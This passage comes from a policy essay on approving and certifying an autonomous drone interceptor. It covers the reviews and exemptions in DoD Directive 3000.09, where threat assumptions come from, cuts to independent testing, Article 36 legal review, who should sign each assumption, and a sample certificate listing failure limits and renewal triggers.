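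The 2023 directive also keeps the stricter wording in one place, its section on testing, which gives the aim as ensuring that weapons function against "adaptive adversaries", with no qualifier. A programme manager and her critics can therefore each quote a passage that supports them. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons, concluded that it did not radically change the 2012 policy.

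### Two senior reviews and their exemptions

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

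At the first review, the officials verify that the weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intends, and that its design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. They also check that lawyers have completed a preliminary review and that the test plans cover "possible adversary actions". Before fielding, they look at the test results and the full legal review, and they confirm that the software can be reprogrammed quickly if it misbehaves. Neither list of checks includes the limits assumed for the enemy, which the officials see only indirectly, through the tests designed around them.

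The site's interceptor would probably need neither review. The directive exempts weapons that defend a staffed installation against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that they engage equipment rather than people and an operator can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The exemption covers only "local defense", which the directive does not define. An interceptor that chases a fleeing drone for 15.6 km might not qualify, which is another reason to limit its flight time.

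An exempt weapon still has to pass tests and a legal review, and the department has to document why it is exempt. But the three senior officials don't review the weapon, so the 45 m/s assumption gets only as much scrutiny as the ordinary purchasing process provides.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version of DoD Directive 3000.09 did not allow this waiver to cover the legal review. The 2023 version drops that exception from its paragraph on waivers, but a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons, and the waiver does not apply to that requirement.

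Congress has since required the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, stating the reason, the system and the expected duration (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). The requirement also applies to any directive that replaces 3000.09. The public may learn much less, because the details can go into a classified annex. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon.

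### When only the enemy changes

A modified version of an approved weapon needs both senior reviews again if it differs substantially from the original in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures". The last criterion reflects the fact that an approval depends on assumptions about the enemy, but the rule applies only to modified weapons. If the enemy fits a bigger motor and the defender changes nothing, there is no modified version to review, and on a literal reading the old approval stands.

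This creates a bad incentive for weapons that need senior review. A defender who rewrites her guidance software to cope with faster drones may have to repeat both reviews, but she keeps her approval if she leaves the software alone, even though the weapon no longer works against those drones.

A separate duty fills part of the gap. The service that owns the weapon must monitor changes in the weapon's design or "operational environment" that call for more testing, and a new enemy drone plausibly counts as such a change. However, this testing is meant to confirm that the weapon will still avoid unintended engagements and resist interference by unauthorised parties. These requirements concern the weapon's conduct rather than its effectiveness, so an interceptor that stays inside its set area could meet them even if it missed every fast drone.

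The monitoring regime that officials look for before fielding is broader because it must detect changes that could contribute to failures, and the directive's definition of failure includes enemy countermeasures. But neither monitoring duty automatically leads to a new approval. The department could fix this by requiring a new review whenever expected countermeasures change substantially, even if nobody has modified the weapon. It could define "substantially" by the limits at which the guarantee fails, so that trivial changes don't trigger reviews.

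### Where a figure like 45 m/s comes from

The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2020), an instruction on the use of intelligence in buying weapons, requires American weapons programmes to use threat information from the intelligence agencies at every stage, rather than choose their own assumptions about the enemy. They must also plan for the threat expected at least ten years after the weapon first becomes operational, and details such as a drone's top speed are hard to forecast that far ahead.

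The main document is the Validated On-line Lifecycle Threat report, which the Department of Defense's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021) describes as the authoritative threat assessment for a particular programme. Specialised intelligence centres write these reports, and the Defense Intelligence Agency validates those for certain categories of major programme. Major programmes and any programme on the operational test office's oversight list must have a report.

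A cheap interceptor may belong to neither group. Its programme office can still ask for a report, but the agencies may lack the staff to write one. An analyst can then compile an unvalidated assessment from finished intelligence, open sources and raw reporting. The guidebook recommends this as often better than nothing. The advice is sensible, but the figure of 45 m/s might then rest on one analyst's reading of a few reports.

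The department also has a close equivalent of the site's failure limits, the critical intelligence parameter, which is a threshold at which a foreign system may compromise the effectiveness of an American one. For the site, "an attack drone faster than 54.5 m/s" would be a natural choice. Intelligence staff watch for evidence that an adversary has crossed the threshold, which they call a breach. When they find one, the programme manager convenes a board to decide what to do. The services are supposed to anticipate breaches and pay for upgrades in advance.

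If the programme registered the site's limits on speed and detection range as two separate parameters, it would miss combinations of the two. A drone that flies at 50 m/s and first appears at 2,750 m breaches neither limit but still gets through. The programme should therefore register the whole boundary:

detection range in metres < 1,000 + 36.7 × attacker's speed in m/s.

Any drone that satisfies this inequality gets through.

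Some certificates in this system attest only that a procedure was followed. A Space Force instruction from the Department of the Air Force provides for a certificate that threat intelligence "was used to inform" a requirement. An official can sign it honestly even if the intelligence is wrong. *Defense Intelligence* (2016), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the department had no certification for some of the staff who gave intelligence support to weapons programmes.

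The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records that a new process for setting military requirements replaced the old one in January 2026. The 2020 instruction had the chairman of the Joint Chiefs review breaches under the old process's rules, and it is unclear whether the new process includes that review. The programme manager's duty to convene a board is in a separate paragraph that does not mention the old process.

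### Fewer people to test it

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is meant to be independent of the people who buy weapons. It sets standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, approves the test plans of the programmes it oversees, and judges whether the tests took adversary action into account. If a test uses a stand-in for an enemy drone, someone must first validate that it portrays the drone accurately.

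In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46, according to Military Times (2025). He said an internal review had found redundant functions that hampered the delivery of weapons. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a news report that the office's budget would fall by 80%. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former defence officials accepted that the cuts could speed up fielding but warned that they might remove critical independent oversight.

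GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects a year later. The office had 173 programmes on its oversight list in 2025, or nearly four for each of the 46 people. The remaining staff had taken on more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. A halt to a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

They had also lost secure workspace. Detailed threat estimates are usually classified, and testers without access to them cannot check assumptions about the enemy, such as whether the test drones resemble the real ones.

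Some staff feared that the services would use a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid certain tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee programmes that use this route. Staffing records and interviews provide strong evidence that the office can do less than before. The evidence that worse weapons will result is weaker, because it consists of predictions by the remaining staff.

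### Pressure to approve faster

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September, 90 days later, and to review it every year. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The department does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rules.

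The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to make sure that military AI is reliable, robust and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Taken seriously, this standard is too demanding for a single contract to meet, so the engineer would also need weaker guarantees for wider envelopes.

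Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues for clarifying the definitions rather than rewriting them entirely. The current definitions don't make clear, for example, whether a swarm sent against one formation of tanks may keep pursuing the tanks individually after they scatter.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed of the rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked in a 12 June letter to Hegseth how the department would stop foreign adversaries from manipulating hastily fielded weapons into killing friendly troops or civilians. An enemy might do this to turn allies against hosting American bases. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* adds that the department has revealed little about how it applies the directive.

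Gallego's question reveals a gap in many worst-case proofs. The theorem about the site assumes an attacker who is trying to reach the 1,000 m circle. An enemy who wants the interceptor to hit an airliner never has to go near the circle, so the theorem doesn't cover him. To cover him, the engineer also has to prove that the interceptor never strikes a crewed aircraft, even when opponents can send false signals.

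Officials who review counter-drone weapons are under particular pressure to avoid delays. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 28 September that told them to treat delays as operational risks. The memo also made Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work, the repository for threat intelligence and hazard assessments in weapon safety reviews. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a corrected version issued on 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Completed legal reviews go to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

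There is a good case for counting the harm from delay, since a site that waits six months for a perfect interceptor has none in the meantime. But the memo, as Vincent describes it, does not also count approvals that rest on an unchecked assumption. An official therefore creates a record against herself by pausing to ask where the 45 m/s figure came from, but not by signing without asking. The body that holds the threat intelligence is also responsible for speed.

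How long an official should wait before approving the interceptor depends on which assumption is in doubt. If the enemy's drones turn out to fly faster than assumed, at 60 m/s, a site with the interceptor is usually no worse off than one without it, unless the commander has removed other defences because she trusted the guarantee. If the interceptor cannot tell an airliner from an attack drone, fielding it early could kill hundreds of people. An official could therefore accept a provisional figure for the drones' top speed, but should delay approval until there is evidence about which aircraft the interceptor will attack.

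### What a lawyer can conclude from a conditional proof

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon. The article does not specify a method or require the state to publish its findings. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but its own rules require a legal review of every autonomous weapon that it buys or modifies.

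The United Kingdom has ratified the treaty, and military lawyers at a Ministry of Defence centre for doctrine carry out its reviews. The ministry's policy for military AI, Joint Service Publication 936, sets a standard of "appropriate human oversight", according to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication. Oversight helps with some assumptions more than others. A person watching the interceptor's camera might recognise an airliner and call off the attack, but cannot increase the interceptor's speed.

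Suppose the engineer gives the reviewing lawyer a proof that the interceptor never leaves a closed area as long as its position estimate is within 50 m of the truth. The lawyer can conclude that, if the model matches the machine, the interceptor will not strike anyone outside the area while that condition holds. Article 36 requires states to determine whether a weapon's use would be prohibited in some or all circumstances, so a conditional result suits it well. The lawyer can recommend approval for closed airspace and require a navigation system that keeps the position error within 50 m despite false signals.

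The reviewer cannot conclude that the condition will hold, because the proof assumes it. She also cannot treat every use outside the condition as unlawful, because the proof may be conservative and the interceptor might still behave well with an error of 80 m.

The proof that the interceptor reaches attackers flying at up to 45 m/s matters much less to the legal reviewer, since the law does not require a weapon to succeed. She is more likely to ask who lives under the point of collision. An attacker flying straight in meets the interceptor 1,200 m from the centre, and the wreckage of both drones falls on ground that the model leaves out. Whether that risk is proportionate depends on the expected military advantage and civilian harm of a particular attack, so the commander has to judge it at the time and it cannot be proved in advance.

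Article 36 has the same gap as the American directive. A new weapon triggers the duty, but a new enemy drone does not.

International rules may eventually become more specific. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. Until then, each state reviews its own weapons using its own estimate of its enemies.

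### Who should sign

No single person knows enough to vouch for the whole guarantee, and each candidate has reasons to lean one way.

| Candidate | Knows best | Knows least | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The equations and the proof | What the enemy is building | Selling the weapon |
| Intelligence service | The enemy's equipment | How the interceptor fails | Avoiding blame for underestimating the enemy |
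| Operational tester | How the interceptor performs in trials | Drones that nobody has captured | Independent, but relies on the department for staff and money |
| Lawyer | The law on the use of force | Whether the technical assumptions are true | Advises the state that wants the weapon |
| Commander | Conditions at the site | Assumptions buried in the model | Suffers if the defence fails, but needs one now |

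The developer is the worst choice to set the assumed limits on the enemy, because narrower limits make the weapon easier to verify and to sell. Just Security notes that contractors often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. The Ukrainian firms that wrongly declared their interceptors ready for jet drones had a similar incentive.

The intelligence service is the best choice for those limits, but it may err in the other direction by setting them too high. An analyst who puts the enemy's top speed at 70 m/s will rarely be blamed if the true figure is 50. But her overestimate would leave the defender without a guarantee, because no outcome can be guaranteed for this interceptor against attackers faster than 60 m/s.

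The order of questions also affects her answer. If officials tell her that the programme fails at 54.5 m/s before asking whether the enemy can exceed that speed, she knows which answer they hope for. She would do better to write down her estimate, with its uncertainty, before she learns the limit. She needs to know the limit afterwards so that she can watch for a breach.

Each party should sign only for what it can check. The developer signs that the guarantee follows from the assumptions, and an independent team reruns the proof. The intelligence service signs for the enemy's speed and equipment, the tester signs that the model matches the machine, and the lawyer signs for the permitted uses. The commander signs that the conditions at her site, such as the detection range and the closed airspace, match those in the proof.

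Someone must then accept the remaining risk, and it should be a senior official whose performance is not judged by how quickly the weapon enters service. The officials who conduct senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 have the rank for this, but they would not review the site's interceptor unless the department narrowed the exemption.

### What the certificate should state

A certificate is useful only if a commander can tell from it when to stop relying on the guarantee. The certificate for the site's interceptor might read as follows.

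| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | The interceptor reaches the attacker before he enters the 1,000 m circle |
| Envelope | One attacker, at most 45 m/s over the ground, detected at 3,000 m and never lost; no jamming, spoofing or decoys; launch within 20 s |
| Grounds | Speed: measurements of captured drones, with dates. Detection: trials with the site's own sensors. Number of attackers: past behaviour only |
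| Margin | Fails above 54.5 m/s, or if detection comes at less than 2,650 m, and sooner if both are worse than assumed |
| Expiry | Three months after the newest evidence about enemy drones |
| Triggers for renewal | An attacker at 48 m/s or more; a detection at 2,880 m or less; two attackers at once; any jamming or decoy; any change to the interceptor or sensors |

The entry for grounds shows where the guarantee is weakest. The speed limit is based on measurements, but the assumption of a single attacker is based only on what the enemy has done so far, and the enemy needs only a second drone to violate it.

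The triggers have to come well before the failure limits. If they are set a third of the way to each limit, at about 48 m/s and 2,880 m, an attacker who reaches both at once leaves about 120 m of detection range to spare. If they are set halfway, at about 50 m/s and 2,825 m, the same kind of attacker gets through.

The expiry date is a matter of judgement. An enemy can fit a new motor in days, so no practical date guarantees that the evidence is current. A three-month limit would at least force somebody to review the estimate four times a year. For a threat that takes years to develop, such as a new type of jet aircraft, annual renewal might be enough.

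The certificate should list guarantees about the interceptor's conduct separately from the guarantee that it will stop attackers, and give them their own justification and expiry dates. If an attacker then appears at 50 m/s, faster than the certificate assumes, only the guarantee of stopping attackers needs renewal, and the interceptor can keep flying while analysts reassess it.
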